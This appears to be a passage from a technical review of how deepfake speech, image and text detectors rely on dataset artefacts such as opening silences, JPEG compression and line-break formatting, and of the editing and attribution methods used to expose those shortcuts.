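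For a detector, this matters most when the source of a file gives away its class, as it does for the Enron e-mails, which are all harmless. Researchers have since asked similar questions about prompt classifiers, and their results belong with the tests on held-out sources. However, the test does not identify the cue. An accuracy of 84.7% could come from subject matter, camera type, compression or all of these, so a developer who wants to clean the data still has to find out which.

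### From a watermark on horses to keypad tones

The best-known case of a heat map exposing a shortcut comes from ordinary image recognition. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues studied a classifier trained on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of photographs of objects such as cars, boats and horses. They mapped the pixels that supported each of the classifier's decisions. For many horse pictures, the strongest support came from a text watermark in the corner that gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the watermark, although Müller and colleagues, who mention the case as a parallel to the silences, write that all of them did. When Lapuschkin's team pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture as a horse.

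In speech, the most thorough early work of this kind concerns ASVspoof 2017, a benchmark for detecting replay attacks, in which an attacker plays a recording of someone's voice to a speaker verification system. A good detector should detect traces left by the loudspeaker, the room and the second microphone. In *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Chettri and Sturm found that genuine files in the dataset could begin with a run of exact zeros, which the replayed files lacked, and used this difference to fool detectors. The organisers then issued a corrected version 2.0.

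Chettri, Mishra and colleagues, in *Analysing the Predictions of a CNN-Based Replay Spoofing Detection System*, examined a network trained on the corrected version. It was close in design to the best single network in the 2017 challenge and had an EER of 10.6%. Their method, SLIME, works as follows:

1. Cut the four-second input into ten pieces of 0.4 seconds.
2. Make 2,000 copies of it, each with a random selection of pieces blanked out.
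3. Run the detector on every copy.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the detector's score from which pieces remain. The weight of each piece is its estimated importance.

Of the 1,507 replayed clips in the training set, the network classified 1,504 correctly with more than 70% confidence. Of the ten pieces in each clip, the most important was the first in 1,208 of these clips and the last in the other 296. The last piece probably matters because software repeats clips shorter than the network's four-second input until they fill it, so the opening of a clip can appear again near the end. For genuine clips, the important pieces were more spread out.

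The researchers then listened to 50 replayed clips and heard tones like those of a telephone keypad at the start of 36. To check whether the edges of the clips mattered, they replaced the first and last 0.4 seconds of every replayed clip that the network had detected with the start of a genuine recording. The EER rose from 10.6% to 29.8%. When they instead cut the beginnings off the replayed clips that the network had missed, so that speech started sooner, the EER fell to 7.8%.

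These edits support the map, but less strongly than one might think from the numbers. The researchers pasted in genuine audio, so a detector that relied on traces of loudspeaker playback might also have changed some of its verdicts. They also made cuts only in clips that the network had already misclassified, so the result had little room to get worse.

Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, went through all the training and development files of version 2.0 by eye and ear. They found several differences between the classes, three of which are easy to count:

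| Share of files with | Genuine, training | Replayed, training | Genuine, development | Replayed, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A click at the start | 36% | 2% | 24% | 0% |
| A keypad tone at the start | 0% | 46% | 0% | 17% |
| More than 10 ms of opening zeros | 19% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The zeros are still there in a version that was supposed to have fixed them. The keypad tone, the most striking artefact, cannot be the only cue. On its own it would identify only 17% of the replayed development files. The network in the SLIME study confidently classified 355 of these files, and in every one the most important piece was the first or the last. At most 158 of them contain a keypad tone, so something else in those pieces mattered in at least 197. It may have been how early the speech starts. In the training set, 69% of replayed clips have speech in the first 0.3 seconds, while 60% of genuine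 ones begin with noise, music or silence.

To correct the data, Chettri and colleagues marked by hand where speech begins and ends and discarded everything outside those points, for both training and testing. Detectors built this way were harder to manipulate with the artefacts. The discarded audio can also contain real evidence of a replay, such as the acoustics of a second room, but the researchers still recommend the method for this dataset and published new baseline results.

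### Measuring silence inside an encoder

Many current speech detectors consist of a large encoder with a small classifier on top. *Evidence Subspace Projection* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the encoder's way of separating fake from genuine speech overlaps with its way of separating silence from speech.

They begin by recording which of the encoder's neurons respond consistently to fake clips and which to genuine ones. The difference between the two patterns is a direction, d, in a space with one dimension for every neuron. They get another direction, s, by comparing silent stretches at the edges of clips with the remaining audio. The share of d that silence explains is

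E = (d · s)² / (|d|² |s|²) = cos² θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If E is 1, the encoder separates fakes from genuine clips in exactly the way it separates silence from speech. If E is 0, the directions are perpendicular. For cues with more than two categories, such as the type of codec, s becomes a subspace with several dimensions, and the researchers divide the share by its effective number of dimensions to keep the comparison fair.

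They applied this to two widely used encoders, XLSR and HuBERT, before either had been trained to detect fakes. On the evaluation part of ASVspoof 2019, silence explained 14.1% of the direction in XLSR and 13.0% in HuBERT, or angles of about 68 degrees. On In-the-Wild, it explained only 0.3% and 0.5%, so the directions were almost perpendicular. The speaker's gender, which should be irrelevant, never explained more than 1.4% on any dataset.

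Training on ASVspoof 2019 roughly doubled the share explained by silence on that dataset, to 30.0% in XLSR and 28.0% in HuBERT. Training on the more varied ASVspoof 5 increased it less, to about 19% in both. In one version of XLSR, further training on a large and diverse collection of deepfakes removed most of the overlap with other properties of the signal, but silence still explained 22.1% on ASVspoof 2019.

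These percentages describe the encoder's response to a particular dataset. The 14.1% figure means that the difference in silence between the classes is plainly visible in the encoder's features, where a classifier could use it. It does not mean that 14.1% of the encoder's decisions rest on silence, because an encoder that has never learned to detect fakes makes no decisions. The figures after training are closer to evidence of use, since training changed the encoder to separate the classes.

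A simpler way to map an encoder is to train a classifier on each layer and see which does best. Elabid and Arar's results show that such comparisons can mislead. On untouched clips from ASVspoof 2019, the first layer of WavLM Base looked useful, with an EER of 3.2%. On trimmed clips, its EER rose to 16.0% and it fell close to the bottom of the ranking. The ranking on untouched clips was therefore partly a measure of how well each layer represents silence, which makes it weak evidence that early layers hold signs of synthesis.

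### Building the suspect into the detector

Another approach gives each suspect cue its own part of the detector instead of using maps. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* describes a detector made of five small classifiers, or experts, each trained to recognise one known flaw of synthetic speech, such as unnatural phase or an over-smooth spectrum. The experts are trained only on genuine recordings and copies of them with a simulated flaw, so that the flaw is the only difference between the classes. Each expert outputs a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours a fake and negative if it favours a genuine clip, and the detector adds the five ratios together.

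On ASVspoof 2019, this detector had an EER of 19.8%, which is poor by current standards. Adding a sixth expert that uses only the durations of silences lowered the EER to about 12%. For fakes from one synthesis system, Tacotron 2 with the WaveRNN vocoder, the five original experts added up to −0.48 on average, slightly in favour of genuine speech, but the silence expert alone contributed 2.27, or odds of roughly ten to one that the clip is fake.

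Here an improvement in the score is the warning sign. The new expert responds only to the lengths of silences, so the dataset's known bias must be making the detector look better. Because the verdict is a sum, the contribution of silence to it is known exactly. However, the approach works only for cues that somebody has thought of, and it shows only how this detector uses silence. A single large network trained on the same clips may use it quite differently.

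### Text detectors that change their reasons

Detectors of machine-made text are easier to inspect when they use measurable features of style. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, described each text by features such as vocabulary variety, sentence length and number of grammatical mistakes. They kept the 30 most useful features for each of two benchmarks. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction, and COLING has a wider mix, including encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers.

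One of their detectors, a set of decision trees called XGBoost, had an F1 score of 96.9 out of 100 on PAN CLEF and 67.2 on COLING. F1 combines the share of machine texts a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The researchers used SHAP, which divides a detector's output among its input features, and found that the most influential features differed markedly between the two benchmarks. They conclude that the detectors often rely on the style of a particular dataset.

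The averages they report for each class make this plausible. In PAN CLEF, modal verbs (such as "could" and "must") make up 1.5% of the words in human text and 0.9% in machine text, but in COLING the figures are 1.2% and 1.4%. The differences in discourse markers and variety of vocabulary reverse in the same way. Much of the human writing in PAN CLEF comes from writers who were told to disguise their style or is fiction from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, so a detector trained on it may partly have learned to recognise old novels.

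But a change in the influential features does not prove that they are artefacts. Language models may differ from human writers in one way when they write fiction and in another when they summarise research. Both sets of features would then be real traces of machine generation that hold only for some kinds of text. Transfer was also better in the other direction, with detectors trained on COLING scoring between 78 and 83 on PAN CLEF, about as well as on COLING itself. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's greater variety may have made the detectors more robust, but also that COLING may be the harder benchmark, which would explain part of the drop from 96.9 to 67.2.

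### Why attribution can mislead

SHAP takes its rule for dividing credit from game theory. For a detector with two inputs, A and B, the credit of A is

½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)]

Here v is the detector's expected score when only the inputs in brackets are known, and v(∅) is its average score when neither input is known. The formula averages the amount A adds to the expected score when B is unknown with the amount it adds when B is known.

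Suppose that A is the length of the opening silence and B is a generation trace, that both average zero, and that in this benchmark they always have the same value. The detector looks only at A, and its score is the value of A. For a clip in which both are 2, there are two common ways to work out v(B), the score when only the trace is known:

- Fill in the missing silence with its overall average, ignoring B. Then v(B) = 0, the silence gets a credit of 2 and the trace gets 0, which correctly describes the detector.
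- Fill in the silence that usually goes with this trace. Then v(B) = 2, and each cue gets a credit of 1, although the detector never uses the trace.

Filling in values independently means running the detector on combinations that never occurred in training, such as a genuine clip's silence with a fake clip's trace, and a complicated network may respond to these arbitrarily. Filling in realistic values avoids this but shares credit between any cues that occur together. In a benchmark with a strong artefact, the artefact and the traces of fakery do occur together, so attribution is least reliable where researchers most need it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own method, because some of the share they attribute to silence may belong to another property that varies with it.

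The outcome also depends on the detector. Ge, Todisco and Evans (2022) trained two related networks to detect speech from the same synthesis system in *Explainable deepfake and spoofing detection*. One network received the raw waveform and the other a spectrogram, which shows how the energy at each frequency changes over time. SHAP mostly highlighted vowels for the waveform network, but often highlighted the first half-second for the spectrogram network. A SHAP map of one network would therefore be a poor guide to what the other uses, or to what is wrong with the fakes. The maps show only the 0.2% of input values with the largest credit, which makes them readable but hides any use of weak cues spread across the whole clip.

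They suspect that the spectrogram network was responding to the shorter opening silences of those fakes. The map cannot confirm this, because the network may instead be using other properties of the highlighted audio, such as the background noise or how abruptly the speech begins. *The Sound of Silence* (2022) gives a reason to consider background noise a possible trace of generation. Its detector did as well on the silent parts alone as on the full recordings, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of synthesising realistic silence.

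One recent experiment does separate these properties. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) kept every pause at its original length but changed its content, by shifting the encoder's features for the pauses most of the way towards those of average genuine silence. With decision thresholds unchanged, the detector AASIST then accepted 99.99% of fakes as genuine, while two others, SLS and CA-MHFA, accepted 47% and 5.5%.

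## Editing the cue in test files

Changing what the pauses contain is a more direct test than any map. A researcher edits only the suspected cue in the test files, leaves the generation traces unchanged, and reruns the detector with the same threshold. If the verdicts change, the detector was probably using the cue.

The main difficulty is that the edit may also damage real evidence. Take the two-cue detector from earlier, whose score is 3 × artefact + 1 × trace, and suppose an edit lowers the artefact in every fake by 3 units, to the level of genuine clips. The average score of the fakes falls by 9. If the edit also removes the trace, the average falls by 10, and the extra point comes from the lost trace rather than the shortcut. On the same files, the AUROC of a detector that used only the trace would drop from 0.76 to 0.50. Edited files can also be unlike anything in the training data,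 which is the same problem that SHAP has with unrealistic combinations.

Researchers have several ways of dealing with this:

- Edit genuine files, which have no generation traces to lose.
- Give the edited files to a detector trained without the cue. If the edit has destroyed the evidence, that detector should fail too.
- Add a placebo, meaning an edit of the same kind that does not move the cue towards the other class.
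- Repeat the edit on a dataset where the cue points the other way.

### Padding speech with silence

Rubio and colleagues ran the widest set of edits on speech. They trained five versions of a detector that combines XLS-R, a large speech encoder, with the RawGAT-ST classifier. They added four seconds of zeros or white noise to the beginning or end of clips, removed frequency bands, mixed in background noise and changed the peak volume. They made each edit once to the fake clips only and once to both fake and real clips.

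Their measure is the relative rise in a detection cost:

δ = (cost after the edit − cost before) / cost before

The cost uses the 2019 challenge's weights, which assume that 5% of clips are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine clip. Accepting every fake gives a cost of 1, and rejecting every genuine clip gives a cost of 1.9.

The most striking result is a δ of 65.95, for a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested on fakes with four seconds of noise added at the start. This detector's cost on untouched clips was only 0.004, so almost any new error produces a huge relative rise. The table converts the relative figures for this edit back into costs, which makes the effect look less dramatic. "Ordinary" means that training included only random noise and distortion, while "with trimming" means a broader set of alterations that also removed silences from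 some training clips.

| Training data and method | Untouched | Fakes padded | Both classes padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, ordinary | 0.004 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, ordinary | 0.006 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2019, with trimming | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, with trimming | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

A cost of 0.27 means that the first detector accepted roughly a quarter of the padded fakes, a serious failure for a detector that made almost no errors before. However, its cost rose only about three times as much as that of the detector trained on the same data with trimming (0.26 against 0.09), whereas the relative figures differ by a factor of about 157. When only the fakes had padding, the two detectors performed about equally well. The detector trained with trimming was less sensitive mostly because it was already much worse on untouched clips.

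Rubio and colleagues describe the detectors trained with trimming as fully decoupled from the shortcut, but the last row of the table doesn't fit this. In that row, noise was added in front of both classes, and the detector's cost more than tripled. It accepted fewer fakes than before, so the increase must come from rejected genuine clips. Padding still strongly affects the detector's decisions, though not as a sign of genuine speech.

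Padding at the start of a clip may also have pushed most of the speech out of the detector's input, which is 64,600 samples, or 4.04 seconds, long. The padding lasts 4.0 seconds, and Rubio and colleagues do not specify whether they added it before or after cutting clips to the input length. If they added it before and kept the start of each clip, less than 0.04 seconds of the original audio remained, leaving almost no speech in which to detect traces of synthesis. Padding at the end avoids this problem because the speech stays where it was. It still raised the first detector's cost to about 0.18, so lost speech can't explain the whole effect.

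ASVspoof 2021 provides better evidence. Rubio and colleagues report that the effect of padding drops sharply there, with δ falling to 0.67 for the same detector and the same edit. The drop is small in absolute terms, since the cost rose from 0.30 to 0.50. When they padded both classes, the cost fell to 0.24. They suspect that the genuine clips in this edition had lost some of their opening silence and that padding partly restored it. This improvement would be expected if the detector takes opening silence as a sign of genuine speech, but not if padding merely damaged evidence.

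The edits to the spectrum illustrate the confound. Removing all frequencies below 2 kHz from both classes raised the cost to about 1.85 for one of the detectors, meaning it rejected nearly every genuine clip. For four of the five detectors, this did more harm in absolute terms than any padding, although Rubio and colleagues call silence the dominant shortcut. They attribute the harm to the loss of real evidence, because this band carries much of what distinguishes human from synthetic speech. That is plausible, but a learned artefact in the low frequencies would produce much the same results. They treat silence differently because they assume that pauses hold few traces of generation, which other researchers dispute.

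Adding the training part of ASVspoof 5 made the corpus more biased, but it made the ordinary detector less sensitive to padding and much more sensitive to loud background noise. With padding, the detector trained on both corpora had a cost of 0.12, against 0.27 for the one trained on 2019 data alone. With loud background noise, its cost rose to 0.30, against 0.02 for the other. Rubio and colleagues point out that the new data also differ between the classes in loudness, so the larger corpus may have replaced part of one shortcut with another.

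### Trimming speech

Elabid and Arar removed silence instead of adding it, and their four combinations of training and test data include the control that padding alone lacks. When they trimmed only the test clips of ASVspoof 2019, the EER of classifiers trained with silence rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the encoder layer. The same edit raised the EER of classifiers trained on trimmed clips by only 0.1 to 4.1 points. So trimming leaves enough evidence in the files for a classifier that has learned to use it.

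This does not fully settle whether the lost cue was an artefact. A classifier trained on trimmed clips never learned the traces that a vocoder leaves in the opening silence, so it can't lose them. Results for individual synthesis systems provide further evidence. Trimming both the training and test clips raised the EER by 17 to 24 points for one system built on Tacotron 2, whose output has no opening or closing silence, and lowered it by about a point for one voice-conversion system. If trimming mainly removed evidence of synthesis, one would expect the EER to rise most for fakes with long silences, but the Tacotron 2 fakes had hardly any silence to trim.

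The size of the effect depends on how one defines silence. With Elabid and Arar's usual cut-off of 40 decibels, a pause stays in the clip if a loud enough click or breath comes before it. Even after this trimming, a classifier that used only the remaining silence had an EER of 32% to 36%, so the cue was weaker but still there. With a stricter cut-off of 15 decibels, the test-only effect at the three best layers grew from 6–10 points to 11–19 points, but trimming removed a median of 54% of each genuine clip, probably including some quiet speech. The milder cut-off therefore tends to understate how much the classifiers rely on silence, and the stricter one may overstate it.

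On In-the-Wild, trimming the test clips changed the EER of classifiers trained with silence by at most 1.1 points. This is surprising because the fakes there have longer silences, so trimming should help by removing a misleading cue. The effect may be small because these silences are much shorter than those of genuine clips in ASVspoof 2019. An edit can leave the error rate nearly unchanged on one dataset even if the same detector clearly relies on the cue on another.

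According to *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the organisers of the 2021 challenge included in each task a hidden subset of clips from which software had removed the stretches without speech, and detectors did notably worse on them. Elabid and Arar note that the top systems' performance dropped more on text-to-speech than on voice conversion, as in their own results. The organisers wrote that a difference in the length of silences should not serve as a cue, but that pauses are a natural part of recorded speech and might hold legitimate evidence. They also had a practical reason for the test, since an attacker can easily cut the pauses out.

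Researchers still use these subsets. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) tests detectors on them because they force a detector to rely on "core spoofing cues". This is reasonable, though a low score could also mean the detector relied on legitimate evidence in the pauses.

### Compressing genuine photographs

In GenImage, the photographs are JPEG files and the generated pictures are not. Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated pictures in the test set and found that detectors trained on the original files increasingly labelled them as photographs. Even with light compression, at quality 95, average accuracy across generators was 53.9%, close to guessing. Nearly all the new errors were generated pictures labelled as real.

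This could be because the detectors learned to treat compression as a sign of a photograph, or because compression erased the traces of generation. To tell which, Grommelt and colleagues took uncompressed photographs of faces from another collection, FFHQ, and compressed them. Photographs have no generation traces, so if compressing one makes a detector more confident that it is real, the detector must be responding to the compression or to something else that compression changes in the photograph.

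A detector trained on the Midjourney part of GenImage classified 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs correctly. When the photographs were compressed as JPEGs, its accuracy on them rose to 94.8% at quality 95, 98.9% at quality 90 and 100% at quality 60. Losing detail normally makes a photograph harder to analyse, so this rise is some of the clearest evidence in the field that a detector uses a dataset artefact. However, the result comes from one detector, and it does not show how much of the drop in accuracy on generated pictures was due to the artefact and how much to compression erasing traces of generation.

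Grommelt and colleagues tested image size by sorting genuine photographs by their dimensions instead of editing them. Their ResNet-50 detectors resize every picture to 224 pixels a side. The amount of resizing depends on the picture's original size, and resizing can leave recognisable marks. A detector trained on BigGAN, whose pictures are 128 pixels square, was right about most photographs but made many errors on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The Midjourney detector did worse on large photographs. They found no clear trend for Stable Diffusion, because its 512-pixel pictures are about as large as most of the photographs. Photographs of different sizes may also differ in subject or quality, so this comparison is weaker than the compression test. Those differences are less likely to explain the errors, however, because the same pattern appeared with different generators.

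They then retrained the detectors using only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and generated pictures compressed to the same quality. On test pictures compressed at quality 95, average accuracy rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. At quality 60 it rose only from 50.6% to 55.1%, so heavy compression remained a problem even for detectors that could not have learned the shortcut.

Also matching the picture sizes cut the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. Even so, ResNet-50's average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, and a newer network, Swin-T, improved by about as much. Accuracy on Wukong fell by around 7 points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion, so the shared picture size had probably contributed to the earlier near-perfect transfer between the two generators.

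Grommelt and colleagues were surprised that transfer across generators improved. All parts of GenImage have the same difference in compression, so removing it should have made transfer harder. They suggest that the matched files forced the detectors to learn more general traces. Alternatively, they suggest that diffusion models trained on JPEG files imitate compression marks, and that the old detectors had learned to tell real marks from imitations, a skill that may not carry over to other generators.

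### Measuring which way the scores move

Accuracy can hide a bias, because an edit may improve results on one class while making them worse on the other. Ricker and colleagues therefore built BIAS-ID around the detector's scores. If C(x) is the score for an image x, from 0 for real to 1 for generated, and T is an edit such as compression, the score shift is

Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x)

They average this score shift separately over real images, giving Δ_R, and over fakes, giving Δ_F. If both averages are near zero, the detector is insensitive to the edit. If the edit destroys evidence, they expect the scores of both classes to drift towards 0.5, so the shifts have opposite signs and roughly cancel. If both classes move in the same direction, the detector associates the edit with one class. Their summary measure, |Δ_R + Δ_F| averaged over several edit strengths, ranges from 0 to 2.

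They checked the measure on three small detectors whose training data they controlled. The first was trained on real and fake images with the same random compression and scored 0.05. The second was trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes, as in GenImage, and scored 1.06. The third was trained on uncompressed photographs and compressed fakes and scored 0.88. An ordinary robustness test, which compresses both classes equally and reports accuracy, gave very similar results for the two biased detectors, although their biases are opposite.

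Among six published detectors, the scores for JPEG compression ranged from 0.075 for B-Free, whose training method aims to remove such biases, to 1.07 for AIDE. AIDE's score is about the same as that of the deliberately biased detector. Yet its average accuracy rose under compression, so judged by accuracy alone, it would have seemed to handle compression well. AIDE had given high scores to uncompressed photographs, and compression lowered these by 0.55 on average, which corrected many false alarms. Compression also lowered the scores of the fakes by 0.53.

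The assumption that lost evidence moves both classes towards 0.5 is questionable, because some detectors may treat an image as real unless they find traces of a generator. If compression erases them, the fakes might fall from an average of 0.9 to 0.1 while the photographs stay at 0.05. The measure would then be 0.8, which looks like a strong bias even if the training files matched perfectly. The shift for real images alone is a safer measure, for the same reason that Grommelt and colleagues used photographs. AIDE's shift of −0.55 on real images passes this stricter test.

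All six detectors were biased for at least one of the edits, which also included WebP compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale. B-Free reacted more to compression on another pair of datasets, so even the best result depends partly on the test images. The method also can't measure biases in subject matter, because no simple edit changes only the subject of a picture.

Uneven files can distort such tests even if the detector has learned nothing from them. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examined methods that use existing networks without training them to separate real images from fake ones. One method compresses and reconstructs an image with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, on the theory that generated images survive this better than photographs. On 1,500 images from GenImage, one version of this method had an AUROC of 0.740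 on the original files and 0.762 after JPEG compression at quality 50, so compression appeared to help detection.

Zhou and Wang attribute the improvement to how the files were saved. The photographs had already been through JPEG compression, so compressing all the images again affected them less than the untouched fakes. When Zhou and Wang saved every image at quality 95 beforehand, the improvement shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, and most of what was left came from one generator, BigGAN. These are small differences on a small test set. The correction changed scores on uncompressed or lightly compressed images by about 0.01 at most. A format difference can therefore mislead someone testing a method's robustness even when it barely affects the headline score.

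They also give a reason for caution about scores below chance. Another method adds noise to an image and measures how much an image encoder's output changes, assuming that it changes less for real images. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, its AUROC was 0.53 with very little noise, 0.41 with more and 0.15 with a lot. The scores fell below chance because this assumption failed for that generator at those settings, not because the method had learned a reversed cue from a training set.

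### Re-wrapping text without changing a word

Text has an advantage over sound and images because a program can check that a formatting edit left every word intact. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, used such a check in the most carefully controlled of these experiments. They took ten sets of scientific texts, such as abstracts and peer reviews, from six published resources, including M4 and two later benchmarks that build on it.

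They first looked for cues in the data by measuring 27 surface features of each text, such as sentence length, punctuation and the number of line breaks. None of these features records which words appear. A logistic regression on them had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, where 1 is perfect) between 0.83 and 1.00. It did best on the three sets of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, with scores from 0.951 to 0.997.

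The reason was that the human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the language models had returned each abstract as a single block. In M4 and SemEval-2024, every human abstract also contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine ones. Labelling abstracts as human if they contain a double space is therefore about 99% accurate on the SemEval abstracts. In the later COLING benchmark, the difference in double spaces has almost gone, but 91% of human abstracts have line breaks, compared with 26% of machine ones.

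None of this proves that any detector uses the formatting. To test that, Voznyuk and Grabovoy edited the machine texts as follows:

1. Measure how human and machine texts in the same set are formatted, including line lengths, double spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes.
2. Strip this formatting from a machine text.
3. Make one copy with human formatting and another with machine formatting. The second copy is the placebo.
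4. Check that all the letters and digits are the same as in the original.
5. Run the detector on both copies.

Let T be the set of machine texts that the detector originally caught. The net reliance score is

R = (share of T that passes as human with human formatting) − (share of T that passes as human with machine formatting)

The subtraction removes verdicts that change only because someone edited the formatting. But the texts in T may be unusual, especially if the detector catches few. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer a second measure, the average score with machine formatting minus the average score with human formatting. It covers all the machine texts and needs no threshold.

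They tested three public detectors, none trained on these benchmarks. One was a ChatGPT detector released with HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. On the arXiv abstracts, giving machine texts human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of this detector's correct verdicts on them, after subtracting the placebo's effect. Its average score fell by 0.20 to 0.27. (The paper's abstract gives 20–27% as the share of reversed verdicts, but in the results those figures are the drop in score.) The average score of an older detector, which OpenAI built for GPT-2, fell by 0.12 to 0.14.

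The edits had little effect on the average score of the remaining detector, RADAR, which changed by less than 0.02 on all three sets of abstracts. Its developers had trained it against a system that paraphrases machine text to evade detection. Despite its insensitivity to formatting, RADAR was a weak detector. It had caught only about a quarter to a third of the machine abstracts before the edits, and some of these were presumably close to its threshold, which may explain why the edits still reversed 5% to 18% of its correct verdicts.

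The cue is reversed in one of the ten sets, IDMGSP, a collection of paper introductions in which 24% of the machine texts and none of the human ones contain line breaks. The HC3 detector's result also changed sign on this set. Machine formatting turned 41.8% of its correct verdicts into "human", compared with 7.9% for human formatting, giving a net score of −0.34. Instability alone would not explain this reversal, and neither would a choice of texts that inflated the effect. On CHEAT, a set of abstracts with almost no difference in formatting between the classes, the effect was close to zero.

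The three detectors treat line breaks as evidence of a human author but do not treat their absence as evidence of a machine. Giving human texts machine formatting changed at most 2% of any detector's correct verdicts. Because these detectors had learned the association from other data, it is probably not specific to one benchmark.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also trained their own detectors, whose scores on the arXiv abstracts depended on how each model's tokenizer handled line breaks. RoBERTa's tokenizer preserves them, and the model scored at least 0.995. DeBERTa's discards them before the text reaches the network, and that model scored between 0.69 and 0.77. On four sets without formatting differences, the RoBERTa detectors scored 0.333, which is what a detector gets by giving every text the same label. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy removed the formatting from the training texts, the score rose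 to 0.652, evidently because the detectors could then learn something more useful from the words.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy report that the makers of RAID, a large 2024 benchmark for text detectors, had noticed similar differences, including numbered lists in generated recipes and regular line breaks, but judged that they had little effect on detection. Both assessments can be right, because formatting differs between collections. In seven of the ten scientific sets, removing the formatting lowered the surface-feature classifier's score by less than 0.03.

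Across the ten sets, the score of that simple classifier closely predicted how much the HC3 detector relied on formatting, with a rank correlation of 0.94. It did not predict how badly detectors trained on one set would do on the others, where the correlation was −0.16. Ten sets is a small sample, but the second result suggests that a strong cue in the training data does not reliably predict failure on other data.

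## Planting or reversing a cue in the training data

Editing test files shows how a trained detector reacts to a cue, but not what in the training data caused the reaction, because the two classes in a benchmark differ in many ways at once. Researchers can test a possible cause by adding a difference themselves. They apply an edit, such as MP3 compression, to one class of the training clips and train a detector on the result, then train another on the original clips with the same network and settings. If the two detectors' results on the same test files differ by more than results normally vary between repeated training runs, the planted link between edit and class is the cause.

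Damaged evidence is less of a problem here, since both detectors receive the same files. In Rubio and colleagues' terms, the experimenter creates the association in the training data and observes whether the detector learns to depend on it. This shows how a detector responds to a cue in its training data, but not whether an existing benchmark contains such a cue.

### Perfect detectors and reversed ones

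In 2023, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues, in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, tried this on ASVspoof 2019 with five edits:

- MP3 compression at a random bit rate;
- white noise, at a random level from as strong as the speech to 30 decibels weaker;
- loudness normalisation to a random target;
- blanking, which replaces some of the stretches without speech with zeros;
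- µ-law coding, which leaves small rounding errors in the signal.

None of these cues is related to whether a machine made the voice. In each experiment, the researchers edited every clip of one class in the training set, then every clip of either the same class or the other class in the test set. They did not change the labels or the number of files.

The table gives the EERs of their simplest detector, a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which checks whether a clip's frequencies fit a statistical model of genuine speech better than one of fake speech. Its EER on unedited clips was 7.92%.

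| Edit | Genuine clips in both sets | Fakes in both sets | Genuine in training, fakes in test | Fakes in training, genuine in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 99.99% | 97.85% |
| White noise | 0.00% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| Loudness | 7.61% | 7.83% | 8.44% | 9.00% |
| Blanking | 2.40% | 0.57% | 81.67% | 90.53% |
| µ-law | 0.41% | 0.38% | 78.79% | 82.02% |

At an EER of 99.99%, a detector misclassifies nearly every clip. Normalising loudness had little effect on the GMM, probably because the target level was random, so a normalised clip was often about as loud as an unmodified one.

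Shim and colleagues also tested two neural networks, LCNN and AASIST. Their paper prints identical EERs for the two in every row but different regression coefficients, so one column of EERs is probably a copying error. Whichever network the figures belong to, its EER was 1.39% on unedited clips and at least 94% when MP3 compression or noise switched classes. Loudness did affect this network, with EERs of 21% and 24% after a switch. With blanking, the EER was 3.5% when the edit moved from genuine training clips to fake test clips, but 35.7% when it moved the other way.

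An EER does not reveal how the scores moved, so Shim and colleagues fitted a regression to them:

s = μ + d·y + β_g·Δ_g + β_f·Δ_f + ε

Here s is the score of a test clip, where higher means more genuine, y is 1 for genuine clips and 0 for fakes, and ε is the part of the score that the model leaves unexplained. Δ_g is 0 if the test clip had the same treatment as the genuine training clips and 1 otherwise. Δ_f is defined the same way for the fake training clips.

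Suppose MP3 compression marks the genuine clips in both sets. A genuine test clip then has Δ_g = 0 and Δ_f = 1, while a fake one has Δ_g = 1 and Δ_f = 0, so the average gap between the classes is d + β_f − β_g. If the compression switches classes between the sets, the gap is d − β_f + β_g. The two coefficients differ only in sign (β_f = β and β_g = −β), so the gaps are d + 2β and d − 2β. For the GMM and MP3 compression, d was 0.287 and β was 0.513, in standard deviations of the scores. The gap is therefore 1.31 when the cue stays with its class. When the cue switches, the gap is −0.74, so fakes score higher on average. For loudness, β was only 0.002.

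The sign and ranking of these coefficients are more trustworthy than their size. The gap on unedited clips should equal d, so d should be the same in all five fits, which share those clips and their scores. Yet d for the GMM ranges from 0.12 in the noise fit to 0.81 in the loudness fit. The model assumes that a helpful cue widens the gap by as much as a misleading one narrows it, but a detector that is already good has far more room to get worse than to improve.

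### Separating the planted link from the edit

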